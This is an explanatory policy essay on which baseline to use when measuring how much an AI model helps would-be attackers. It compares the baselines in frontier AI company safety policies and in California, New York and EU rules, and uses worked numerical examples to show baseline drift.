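# Which baseline to use when measuring AI uplift against thresholds for intolerable misuse

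## What uplift is and why it needs a baseline

In AI safety policy, uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with only the tools and information they are assumed to have already, which are called the baseline. The tasks that matter most are those that could lead to mass harm, chiefly making biological or chemical weapons and attacking computer systems. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, use uplift to judge when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. The amount of uplift depends on the baseline, so the same model can give large uplift to someone who would otherwise have only a search engine, but almost none to someone who has already downloaded an equally good model.

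### The Seoul commitments

A few AI companies wrote limits on dangerous capabilities into their own policies before the UK and the Republic of Korea hosted an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. On the opening day, 16 companies agreed to a common set of voluntary promises, as the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai.

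Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents), each company promises to publish a safety framework. The framework must set intolerable-risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". If safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and security can't keep the risk below a threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model.

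Companies may base a threshold on model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model. They must explain how they chose the threshold and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it. The text does not mention a baseline, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises comparison with "appropriate base cases".

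At the end of the summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI's role in building biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

### Why misuse thresholds measure a difference

People carry out cyberattacks without AI, and a few groups have tried to make biological weapons without it. A limit on the total risk of such attacks would hold a developer responsible for harm its model played no part in. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) therefore recommends that thresholds for risks that AI makes worse should usually refer to the increase AI causes. It separates these from risks that AI creates, such as an AI system escaping human control, which have no earlier level to subtract. It also holds that a model must at least be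 a cause of the harm, and borrows the legal test of whether the harm would have occurred but for the model. Applying that test requires a baseline, which is a description of the world without the model.

A second reason to measure uplift is that there is little evidence from which to estimate the total probability of catastrophes, which are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) points out that a comparison can still be informative when the total is unknown. Researchers can give two groups the same harmless stand-in task, let one group use the model, and compare the results. Company policies reflect this. Meta's framework, for example, defines its high and moderate thresholds by "the level of uplift" a model provides towards a threat scenario (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

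In symbols, let $S(B)$ be the share of people who complete a task with the baseline tools $B$, and $S(B+M)$ the share who complete it with those tools plus the model $M$. Then

$$U(M \mid B) = S(B+M) - S(B).$$

If 30 people in 100 succeed with the model and 20 in 100 without it, uplift is 10 percentage points. A study can measure time taken or quality of work instead of the success rate, and the subtraction is the same. The comparison tools, $B$, appear in both terms. Better tools raise $S(B)$. If those tools already provide most of what the model offers, they raise $S(B+M)$ by much less, so uplift falls even though the model has not changed.

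Marginal risk applies the same subtraction to harm. It is the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline, whereas absolute risk is the total risk from all sources. Marginal risk depends not only on uplift but also on how many people want to cause harm, what other resources they have, and how well society can defend itself. Other things being equal, ten points of uplift adds less risk on a task that two people in the world would attempt than on one that thousands attempt every day.

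The word "absolute" has a second, easily confused use here. Koessler and colleagues want the *increase* in risk stated in absolute terms, meaning as an amount rather than a percentage of the earlier risk. For example, they note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. An increase stated as an amount is still marginal risk.

Older industries mostly limit total risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, a figure that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts with AI practice. Some tests are relative, such as GAMAB in European transport regulation. Under GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. GAMAB therefore permits no increase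 in risk, while an uplift threshold permits any increase below the threshold.

### The candidate baselines

Five comparison points come up repeatedly in the debate.

- No AI. The person has every ordinary resource except an AI model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows this approach: its researchers first estimate each step of an attack as it would go without language models, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review, and only then estimate what the models add.
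- The tools of a fixed past year. The person has the technology of 2021, say, or 2023, and the date stays put as AI advances. The choice of year matters a little, since by 2023 the first popular chatbots were already in use.
- Internet search alone. The person may search the web but may not use an AI model. The web is whatever it happens to be on the day of the test, which is the difference from a fixed year.
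- The best open-weight model. The person has already downloaded the most capable model that is free for anyone to take.
- A competitor's model. The person can use a rival company's product, which may run only on that company's servers and may have safeguards of its own.

Williams and colleagues list two more baselines: a company's own previous model and human performance on the task. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reduce the choice to two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI models, often set at a date such as 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers do not consistently specify which type they mean.

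The two types leave some hard cases open. Koessler and colleagues ask whether a baseline that includes current AI should count the developer's own earlier models or only those of its competitors. They also ask whether it should count models that competitors have not yet released but probably will. If it does, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Koessler and colleagues do not answer either question, and say only that whoever sets a threshold needs to define the baseline clearly.

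### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that turn an input into an output. A developer can host the model, keeping the weights on its own servers and letting customers send in requests, or release it as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that most releases leave out the training code and data.

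The developer of a hosted model can watch for abuse, close an account, fix a weakness for every user at once or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a copy that someone else has downloaded. Websites that distribute weights can take a model down, which puts off many casual users, but a determined person can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. Z.AI, which co-developed that framework and signed in Seoul as Zhipu.ai, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened hosted access, and it released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

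Safeguards are also easier to remove from a downloaded model. Anyone with the skill can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples, until it stops refusing harmful requests. Tse and colleagues stress that a professional team can remove the safeguards and repost the model for people who could never have removed them themselves. They would therefore judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it, rather than by how it behaves at release. However, they add that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, so a novice, a person with at most basic training in the field, may be unable to use a model even if it is free to download.

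Open-weight models are especially important to a post-AI baseline because they stay in it permanently, whereas a hosted model drops out if its developer withdraws it or fixes its safeguards. Each stronger open-weight release raises the baseline for every later model, an effect known as baseline drift.

### The framework of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues

The idea of marginal risk entered this debate through an argument about whether developers should publish model weights. By early 2024, researchers had shown that open language models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Others replied that this information was already on the internet. Both claims were correct, but the two sides still disagreed about whether the models were a risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed settling such disputes by asking how much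 open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or pre-existing technologies such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) notes that an earlier policy brief by members of the same group had outlined the idea. The definition includes two baselines, closed models and older technology, and leaves the analyst to choose between them.

Their framework has six steps.

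1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the kind of misuse, how it would proceed, who would attempt it and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency need separate analyses.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Criminals sent fraudulent emails long before language models could write them.
3. Describe the existing defences, also without open models. These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as criminal penalties.
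4. Present evidence of marginal risk. Given the risks and defences already in place, what do open models add?
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition. Defenders will adapt, and they can use open models too.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, including any about how fast models will improve.

Existing defences are a separate step because uplift on a task may not lead to harm. A model may write a far more convincing fraudulent email, and a filter may stop it exactly as it would have stopped a clumsy one. Defences can also fail when a flood of AI-generated material overwhelms the people who police it. In the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues allow other baselines, even hypothetical ones. An analyst could compare publishing the weights with offering the same model only as a hosted service, but would then have to assess how well the hosted model's safeguards work,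 since users get around those too.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those studies, taken alone, could not establish an increase in risk, but this did not show that the risks were small. Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers and defenders had both used such tools for years. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models let non-experts produce images of a specific person and the available defences were weak.

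The February 2024 verdict on security flaws rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that reports of malicious actors using AI in cyberattacks had become more frequent and more detailed. A finding of low marginal risk can become outdated even when the method behind it is sound.

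Kapoor and colleagues also say that the framework provides no way to weigh the benefits of a release against the added risk, and that it covers only kinds of misuse people have already thought of.

Developers have since used marginal risk to decide how to protect their hosted models as well as open ones. The original question was whether to publish a model's weights, and comparing consequences is the right way to choose between two courses of action. "Intolerable", however, describes a level of risk, and the Seoul text, which refers to severe risks "posed by a model or system", does not specify whether that level applies to one model's contribution or to the total risk in the resulting world.

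A baseline can be used to measure either what a single release changes or how much risk AI has added in total. A developer deciding whether to hold a model back needs a post-AI baseline, which includes what attackers can already get, because withholding something they already have prevents very little. A government deciding how much to spend on defences, or whether the overall danger has become unacceptable, needs a pre-AI baseline, because an attack does the same harm whether one model made it possible or ten models each contributed a little. The two measurements can differ widely for the same model at the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases from successive releases can compound into a substantial rise in total risk, even if each one looked acceptable at the time.

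## The baselines written into thresholds, company policies and laws

The Seoul commitments left each company to set its own thresholds and choose its own baseline. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Some thresholds compare a model with the tools available in a stated year, so the baseline stays fixed. Others compare it with whatever is public at the time, so they can loosen as free AI models improve. Several have no stated baseline, and the relevant laws mostly leave the choice to developers.

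### The Berkeley recommendations

In February 2025, Raman and colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity recommended intolerable-risk thresholds as a starting point for companies and governments. A model crosses their threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it is "substantially more useful than baseline sources" to someone with malicious aims. They name internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals as baseline sources, but no AI models.

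They then put numbers on "substantially". There is a separate test for each way evaluators measure uplift, and a model crosses the threshold if it meets the relevant test at any stage of an attack.

- Where evaluators estimate an attacker's probability of success, given an attempt, the model raises it by at least 25 percentage points.
- Where evaluators score attack plans for accuracy, completeness or similar qualities on a scale of 0 to 100, the model raises the score by at least 25 points.
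- Where evaluators measure people against experts in some other way, the model takes a non-expert at least halfway to expert level, and the gain is at least 10 points.

Let $n$ be the non-expert's score with the baseline sources, $m$ the same person's score with the model added, and $e$ the expert's score. The halfway test is then

$$m - n \ge \max\left(\frac{e-n}{2},\ 10\right).$$

If non-experts score 20 and experts score 50, a model meets the threshold when it raises non-experts' score to 35, a gain of 15 points. If experts score 90, the threshold is 55 and the required gain is 35 points. The halfway test is therefore stricter than a 25-point test when the gap between non-experts and experts is under 50 points, and more lenient when the gap is wider.

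The halfway test is also less sensitive to the baseline. When better tools raise the non-expert's starting score by one point, the line rises by a full point under a 25-point test but by only half a point under the halfway test, as long as expert scores stay the same. For example, if free tools lift non-experts from 20 to 40 while experts remain at 90, the 25-point line moves from 45 to 65 and the halfway line moves from 55 to 65.

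A threshold set at a fixed number of percentage points works poorly for attacks that almost always fail. A model that raised an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 20% would make success twenty times as likely but still fall short of the 25-point threshold.

Raman and colleagues call their numbers provisional. They wanted a threshold above "detectable", since a large enough study can detect a trivial effect, and below "severe", which they equate with a non-expert reaching expert level. The 25-point figure roughly matches a "yellow line" that Anthropic used in its evaluations. It reflects existing practice and judgment rather than an estimate of how many deaths a given uplift would cause.

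They stop short of expert level to leave a margin of safety, especially for open-weight models, which other people can make more capable after release. They would also leave a margin by ignoring safeguards when applying some thresholds, because users can get round almost all safeguards. They let developers compare the threshold with either the average uplift in a study or the upper end of its confidence interval. If the interval includes the threshold, they want a larger study.

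The appropriate baseline also depends on the attacker. Most evaluations compare a model with web search. Raman and colleagues think this is a reasonable starting point because relatively many potential attackers have little technical skill. For skilled attackers, they suggest also comparing the model with specialist textbooks and technical documents that are not on the open internet. Adding these sources to the baseline will tend to reduce the measured uplift.

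They name no baseline sources for cyberattacks. Their tests include whether models change attackers' methods faster than defences can develop, and whether attacks spread to targets that weren't attacked before. They suggest that a firm limit may make sense earlier for CBRN weapons than for cyberattacks, because people can patch software more quickly than they can build physical defences.

#### Their case against comparing only with other models

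Raman and colleagues accept that comparing a model with others already available can be valuable for working out what its release would add, but they object to relying on that comparison alone. If developers judge each model only against those already available, every release can be somewhat more dangerous than the last and then become part of the baseline for the next. They warn that this "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk from AI models overall".

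If the rule lets each release add at most a fixed number of points, the total risk grows linearly with the number of releases. It grows exponentially if the permitted increase is a percentage of the existing risk, or if the number of releases grows exponentially over time. The objection holds in either case, because no single comparison limits the total.

They consider the problem worst for open-weight models, which stay in the comparison permanently. They therefore reject any policy that makes an open-weight release depend on comparison with the developer's previous one, which they call "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". They add that the many models with inadequate safeguards already in circulation are no excuse for releasing another.

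However, a remark in their case study on CBRN weapons seems to suggest the opposite: the baselines "should also consider unmitigated risks from other LLMs" (large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots). This could mean that evaluators should add existing models to the baseline alongside the older sources, which would raise the baseline and bring in the comparison the paper has just warned about. It could also mean that evaluators should take account of the danger from existing models without letting it excuse a new one. The second reading fits better, since the remark refers back to the part of the paper that contains the warning. But an evaluator who had only the case study could reasonably choose the first, and might then pass a model that was intolerable when measured against technical manuals.

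### Baselines fixed at a past year

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, has two levels of capability, High and Critical. A model is High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a High model. The 2021 baseline is in effect a pre-AI one, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It will not include newer free models, however good they become.

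OpenAI also refers to 2021 in its five criteria for deciding which kinds of risk to track. One criterion is that a risk be "net new", meaning that an attacker could not cause the outcome at the same scale or cost using existing tools ("e.g., available as of 2021") without frontier AI.

The comparison differs for other thresholds in the framework. A model is High for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The framework gives no year for this comparison, so it is unclear whether a bottleneck still counts as existing if a free model has already removed it. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI compares its researchers' productivity with what it was in 2024. The Critical level for biological and chemical weapons describes something the model can do, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, so it needs no baseline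 tools.

In May 2026, OpenAI kept the 2021 baseline in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations. The framework divides CBRN capability into three tiers. Tier 2 repeats the 2021 wording. Tier 1 covers models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", as well as those that offer experts minor help. Its baseline has no date.

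These two tiers can conflict when a new model is no better at helping a novice than a free model anyone can download. If "publicly available information" includes what the free model provides, the new model offers minimal advantage and belongs in Tier 1. Compared with the tools of 2021, however, it may belong in Tier 2. OpenAI does not explain how to resolve this, but it describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, which favours the higher tier.

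Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 also used a fixed year as its baseline. Its threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic science background obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Anthropic would compare what potential attackers could achieve with "full model access versus 2023-level online resources". Anthropic assumed these attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start.

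Anthropic explained in a footnote that it wanted to measure risk "relative to the world in 2023" to understand how much risk the current generations of models were creating. It conceded in the same footnote that the comparison is "hard to make in practice". Researchers cannot easily give a control group the internet as it was in 2023, or recruit people who have learned nothing from chatbots since then.

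Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, kept the 2023 comparison. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, had one threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and another for novel kinds. Both thresholds referred to AI systems that could "significantly help" attackers, and neither stated a baseline.

In May 2026, Anthropic revised one of these thresholds, the one for novel weapons, and it again refers to a specific year. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July 2026, describes AI that can substitute for scarce human expertise, letting a well-resourced team carry out a project that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with an example: "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

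The new footnote explicitly includes AI models, whereas the earlier policy referred to online resources. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so this baseline includes some modern AI. But the baseline is fixed, and the models of 2026 are far more capable than those it includes.

The threshold for known weapons, the direct successor to the one that had the 2023 baseline, still has no baseline. It applies to AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and Anthropic recommends that developers show that such people "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using their products. Both phrases involve a comparison with an unstated baseline. A fixed year would probably make the most difference for this threshold, since free models are likely to match the best hosted ones on established science before they can replace a world-leading specialist.

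Anthropic put its baselines in an appendix and in footnotes. METR quotes the main text of Anthropic's 2025 policy, so it shows the CBRN threshold without a baseline, although the policy had one.

### Baselines that move, and thresholds without one

Amazon's threshold for CBRN weapons, as METR quotes it, requires "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". The uplift must come from expert-level, interactive instruction and must enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool, and it uses the same comparison in its cyber threshold.

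Following that example, an evaluator would probably give the control group a search engine and no AI model, which is an internet-only baseline. But an open-weight model is also a publicly available tool. If a free model could already give a non-expert most of the same instruction, an evaluator could find that Amazon's model added little beyond it, and the threshold would have loosened without any change to Amazon's policy.

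Microsoft's policy, also called the *Frontier Governance Framework*, goes further. It rates a model's CBRN risk as low if the model doesn't respond to relevant questions or gives only "information that is already publicly available", and the high and critical ratings depend on "meaningful uplift" or much lower barriers for attackers. When Microsoft assesses a model's overall risk, it considers the uplift beyond currently available tools and information, expressly including current open-weight models. This is a post-AI baseline that rises with each stronger open-weight release.

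Google DeepMind's threshold refers to uplift that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale". In METR's quotation, a note in square brackets specifies a "baseline without generative AI". This baseline excludes generative AI but is not tied to a date, so better open-weight models do not raise it, although new textbooks or ordinary software could. METR's quotation of Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which also refers to additional harm, has no such note.

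Meta's wording is the hardest to classify. Meta bases its thresholds on the extent to which "frontier AI would uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. If "frontier AI" means the technology as a whole, the comparison is with everything else an attacker could use, which amounts to a pre-AI baseline. If it means the model under assessment, two equally capable models could both fail to count as uniquely enabling a scenario, because each could be replaced by the other. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk, so the choice between these readings could determine whether development stops.

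Other policies set thresholds without a baseline. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, describes a model that enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. xAI's limit for biology and chemistry measures its safeguards, and the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. Such thresholds do not loosen when other companies release better models, but they also do not show how much a model adds to the risk.

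Magic, which develops AI for programming, tests whether a model cuts certain costs for an expert cyber attacker at least tenfold. The result depends on whether the original costs already reflect help from existing AI, and the METR excerpt does not make this clear.

The table compares the wording for chemical and biological weapons, or for CBRN weapons where a policy groups them together.

| Document | What the threshold compares the model with | Do better free models raise the baseline? |
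|---|---|---|
| Raman and colleagues, February 2025 | Internet archives, scientific literature, technical manuals | No, unless evaluators add other models |
| OpenAI, April 2025, and OpenAI, May 2026 | Tools available in 2021 | No |
| Anthropic, October 2024, and Anthropic, May 2025 | Online resources of 2023 | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026, known weapons | Not stated | Unclear |
| Anthropic, July 2026, novel weapons | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | No |
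| Google DeepMind, quoted by METR, December 2025 | A world without generative AI | No |
| Amazon, quoted by METR, December 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Yes, if they count as public tools |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Yes |
| Meta, quoted by METR, December 2025 | Whatever frontier AI does not "uniquely enable" | Unclear |

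Alaga and Chen found this inconsistency in their review. A threshold also needs to state an amount of uplift as well as a baseline. OpenAI's 2021 comparison is precise about the tools, but "meaningful" assistance could be 5 percentage points or 50. Raman and colleagues give exact amounts and name the kinds of source, but do not set a date for those sources.

IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares government guidance with company policy, gives an example of a threshold with both parts. The threshold would limit the chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI to 0.01 percentage points, counting only catastrophes that would not have been possible without AI. This limit would be very hard to check because such catastrophes are so rare.

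### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law, as quoted by METR, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

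On an ordinary reading, a model can "materially contribute" to harm that would have occurred without it. Suppose an attacker uses one of three equally capable models. Either of the others would have served, but the model used still contributed to the attack. A developer could not easily escape the California definition by pointing to an equally dangerous competitor.

The law sets its own baseline through an exclusion. Information that a model outputs does not count towards catastrophic risk if the public can already get it, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. (The chatbots and open-weight models in this debate are foundation models, meaning general-purpose models trained on broad data.) A developer can therefore point to a textbook or website that contains the same information, but not to another company's free model. If foundation models counted as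 sources, each open-weight release could widen the exclusion for every later model.

The exclusion covers only information, but much of the concern is about interactive help, such as working out why a particular experiment failed, which may have no equivalent on any website. The exclusion also has no cutoff date, so it covers more as more information becomes public. Some of that information comes from AI. If someone posts a model's answer on a website, the website may then count as a source other than a foundation model. Finally, the exclusion applies to the legal definition of catastrophic risk and does not set the baseline for the thresholds developers write for themselves.

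New York's RAISE Act relies on causation instead. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harm that a developer's model had caused or materially enabled, if it involved at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. If another person carried out the attack, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the attack had to be foreseeable and preventable. This requires judging how much the model mattered, but the text didn't say which tools to compare it with. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

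The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to meet their duties under the AI Act, also leaves the baseline unspecified. Its definition of CBRN risk, which METR reproduces, includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Companies that sign the code must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company would seemingly need to establish how high a barrier was before measuring how far a model lowered it, but the code's wording on tiers does not specify whether to start from a world with AI or without it.

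Developers therefore fill the gap with their own policies. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both California's law and the EU code, so its 2021 baseline is now part of a document that California requires it to follow. The legal setting has also lowered the scale of harm. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a figure close to California's, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. Both use the 2021 baseline. Anthropic addresses California's definition in a separate compliance document, so the baseline in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not automatically have the same legal force.

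## How the baseline changes the verdict: worked examples

OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, while Microsoft considers what is available now, including open-weight models. These two baselines can give opposite verdicts on the same model, and the gap between them widens as free models improve. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and rival models, so the examples below use invented numbers. They apply the 25-point test and the halfway test from Raman and colleagues, first with the kind of baseline they were written for and then with a post-AI one.

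### Five releases under a 25-point threshold

Suppose 10% of novices can complete a harmful task using internet search alone. Over several years, developers release Models A to E, which raise the success rate to 25%, 40%, 55%, 70% and 85%. All five are open-weight, and novices can download each model before the next one is assessed. A model breaches the threshold if its uplift is at least 25 percentage points. For Model A, no free model exists yet, so both baselines are internet search.

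| Model | Success rate with the model | Uplift over internet search | Uplift over the best free model | Success rate that would breach, against the best free model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | +15 | +15 | 35% |
| B | 40% | +30 (breach) | +15 | 50% |
| C | 55% | +45 (breach) | +15 | 65% |
| D | 70% | +60 (breach) | +15 | 80% |
| E | 85% | +75 (breach) | +15 | 95% |

Model B and every later model breach the threshold when compared with internet search, but none of them does when compared with the best free model. The last column shows baseline drift. The threshold stays at 25 points, but the success rate needed to breach it rises from 35% to 95%.

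The five small uplifts add up to the full rise from 10% to 85%. If $S_0$ is the success rate with internet search and $S_k$ is the rate after the $k$-th release, then

$$(S_1 - S_0) + (S_2 - S_1) + \dots + (S_k - S_{k-1}) = S_k - S_0,$$

because everything in between cancels. Keeping each bracket below 25 points only keeps the total below $25k$ points, and nothing limits $k$.

If ten groups attempt the attack each decade and succeed as often as the novices in the study, an average of one attack per decade would succeed with internet search alone, and 8.5 would succeed after Model E's release. Each release adds only 1.5 to the average. The total would be higher still if better odds led more groups to try.

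The US aerospace industry has faced a similar problem of dividing up acceptable risk. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler and colleagues, it once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the same total. Koessler and colleagues conclude that the less a threshold covers, the stricter it should be. By the same reasoning, if society would accept at most 25 points of uplift in total, and five releases had to share it equally, each could add only 5. But this division is harder for AI than for rocket launches, which had three known dangers, because nobody knows how many models will be released.

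Model B passes only because Model A was released first. If Model A's developer had kept the weights private, Model B's uplift over the best free tools would have been 30 points, which breaches the threshold. Model B's developer could therefore find a breach in March and get a passing result in May, with the same model and the same threshold wording, because another company published Model A in April.

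A single reckless release can have a larger effect. Suppose the baseline is still internet search at 10%, and a developer ignores the threshold and publishes the weights of a model that gives 60% success. This is a clear breach on either baseline. Once people have downloaded it, however, a more careful developer can release a model that gives 80% success, because it adds only 20 points over the downloaded model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, warns in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that irresponsible developers can shift the baseline for everyone in this way. It calls the slower build-up through small increases "risk creep".

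A post-AI baseline is also harder to test against. With 100 novices in each group, a study that found 55% success with Model C and 40% with Model B would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 29 points. That includes the 25-point threshold, so Raman and colleagues would want a larger study. A study of the same size comparing Model C with internet search would give an interval of about 34 to 56 points, which is enough to conclude that the uplift exceeds the threshold.

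### The ceiling

Success rates stop at 100%, so uplift can't exceed 100 minus the baseline. Once a free model gives novices a success rate above 75%, no later model can add the 25 points needed to breach the threshold. In the example, this happens when Model E becomes free, because even a perfect successor would add only 15 points. The threshold would then permit any release, even though novices would be more likely to succeed than ever before.

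Three releases that each add 24 points, one short of a breach, raise the baseline from 10% to 34%, then 58%, then 82%. No later model can then breach the threshold, because fewer than 25 points remain. The ceiling may also be lower than 100%, since some attempts will fail however good the advice is. If the best anyone can achieve is 90%, the threshold becomes unreachable once free models give more than 65%, and Model D is enough to pass that level.

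A stricter threshold postpones the problem. If the threshold were 10 points, all five models would breach it, and a breach would remain possible until free models gave more than 90% success. But a series of models that each added 9 points would still stay under the threshold.

The same thing can happen with estimates of catastrophic risk. In the comments on a forum post titled *marginal risk is bs*, one reader imagines three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. Whichever developer goes first brings the probability of catastrophe to 80%, the second brings it to 96%, and the third brings it to 99.2%. The second adds 16 points and the third only 3.2, so a 25-point threshold for added risk would stop only the first developer, even though all three are equally dangerous.

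Holding back one more model would prevent very little, so the ceiling is defensible if the only question is whether to release that model. But if the threshold is supposed to mark an intolerable level of risk, the ceiling isn't defensible, because most novices can now succeed even though no release along the way counted as intolerable.

### The halfway test

Under the halfway test, a model breaches the threshold if it takes a non-expert at least halfway to expert level and the gain is at least 10 points. Suppose non-experts score 20 with older sources and experts score 80. Halfway between them is 50, so that is the breach point. The next table shows how the breach point moves as free models raise the non-expert's starting score.

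| Non-expert's score with baseline tools | Gap to expert | Half the gap | Gain required | Breach point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| 50 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 65 |
| 65 | 15 | 7.5 | 10 | 75 |
| 75 | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 85 |

The 10-point minimum starts to determine the breach point in the third row. Without it, the breach point would approach the expert's score (50, 65, 72.5, 76.25) but never pass it. The minimum pushes the breach point above the expert's score as soon as free models lift non-experts past 70. This minimum is sensible with a fixed baseline, because it stops trivial gains from counting as a breach, but with a moving baseline it makes the test more lenient just as non-experts are approaching expert level.

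If each model became the baseline for the next, four releases could raise non-experts' scores from 20 to 49, 64, 73 and finally 82 without breaching the threshold. The last score is higher than the expert's, although Raman and colleagues meant the threshold to come well before that level. If the baseline had stayed at 20, the second release would have breached the threshold by raising the score to 64.

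Experts can use free models too. If that raises their score from 80 to 95, the breach point in the second row rises from 65 to 72.5. An evaluator therefore has to specify the expert's tools as well as the non-expert's.

Models working alone already outscore people on some tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports scores of about 52% for leading models on a virology test, against about 22% for human experts. A model's own score is not the same as the score of a person using it. But if non-experts with free models came to outscore unaided experts, half the remaining gap would be negative, and only the 10-point minimum would still apply.

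### Percentages instead of points

Koessler and colleagues prefer to state increases as amounts rather than percentages, and this choice matters a great deal when the baseline is moving. Models A to E each add 15 points to the best free tools, but as percentages of the baseline, those increases are 150%, 60%, 38%, 27% and 21%.

A rule against relative increases of 50% or more would stop Models A and B and allow the other three, even though all five add the same number of successful attacks. It would allow an increase of just under 5 points when the baseline was 10%, but just under 30 points when the baseline was 60%. It would also stop working at a lower baseline than the 25-point test, because a success rate above 67% cannot rise by half. A percentage rule does better with attacks that almost always fail, which the 25-point test handles poorly.

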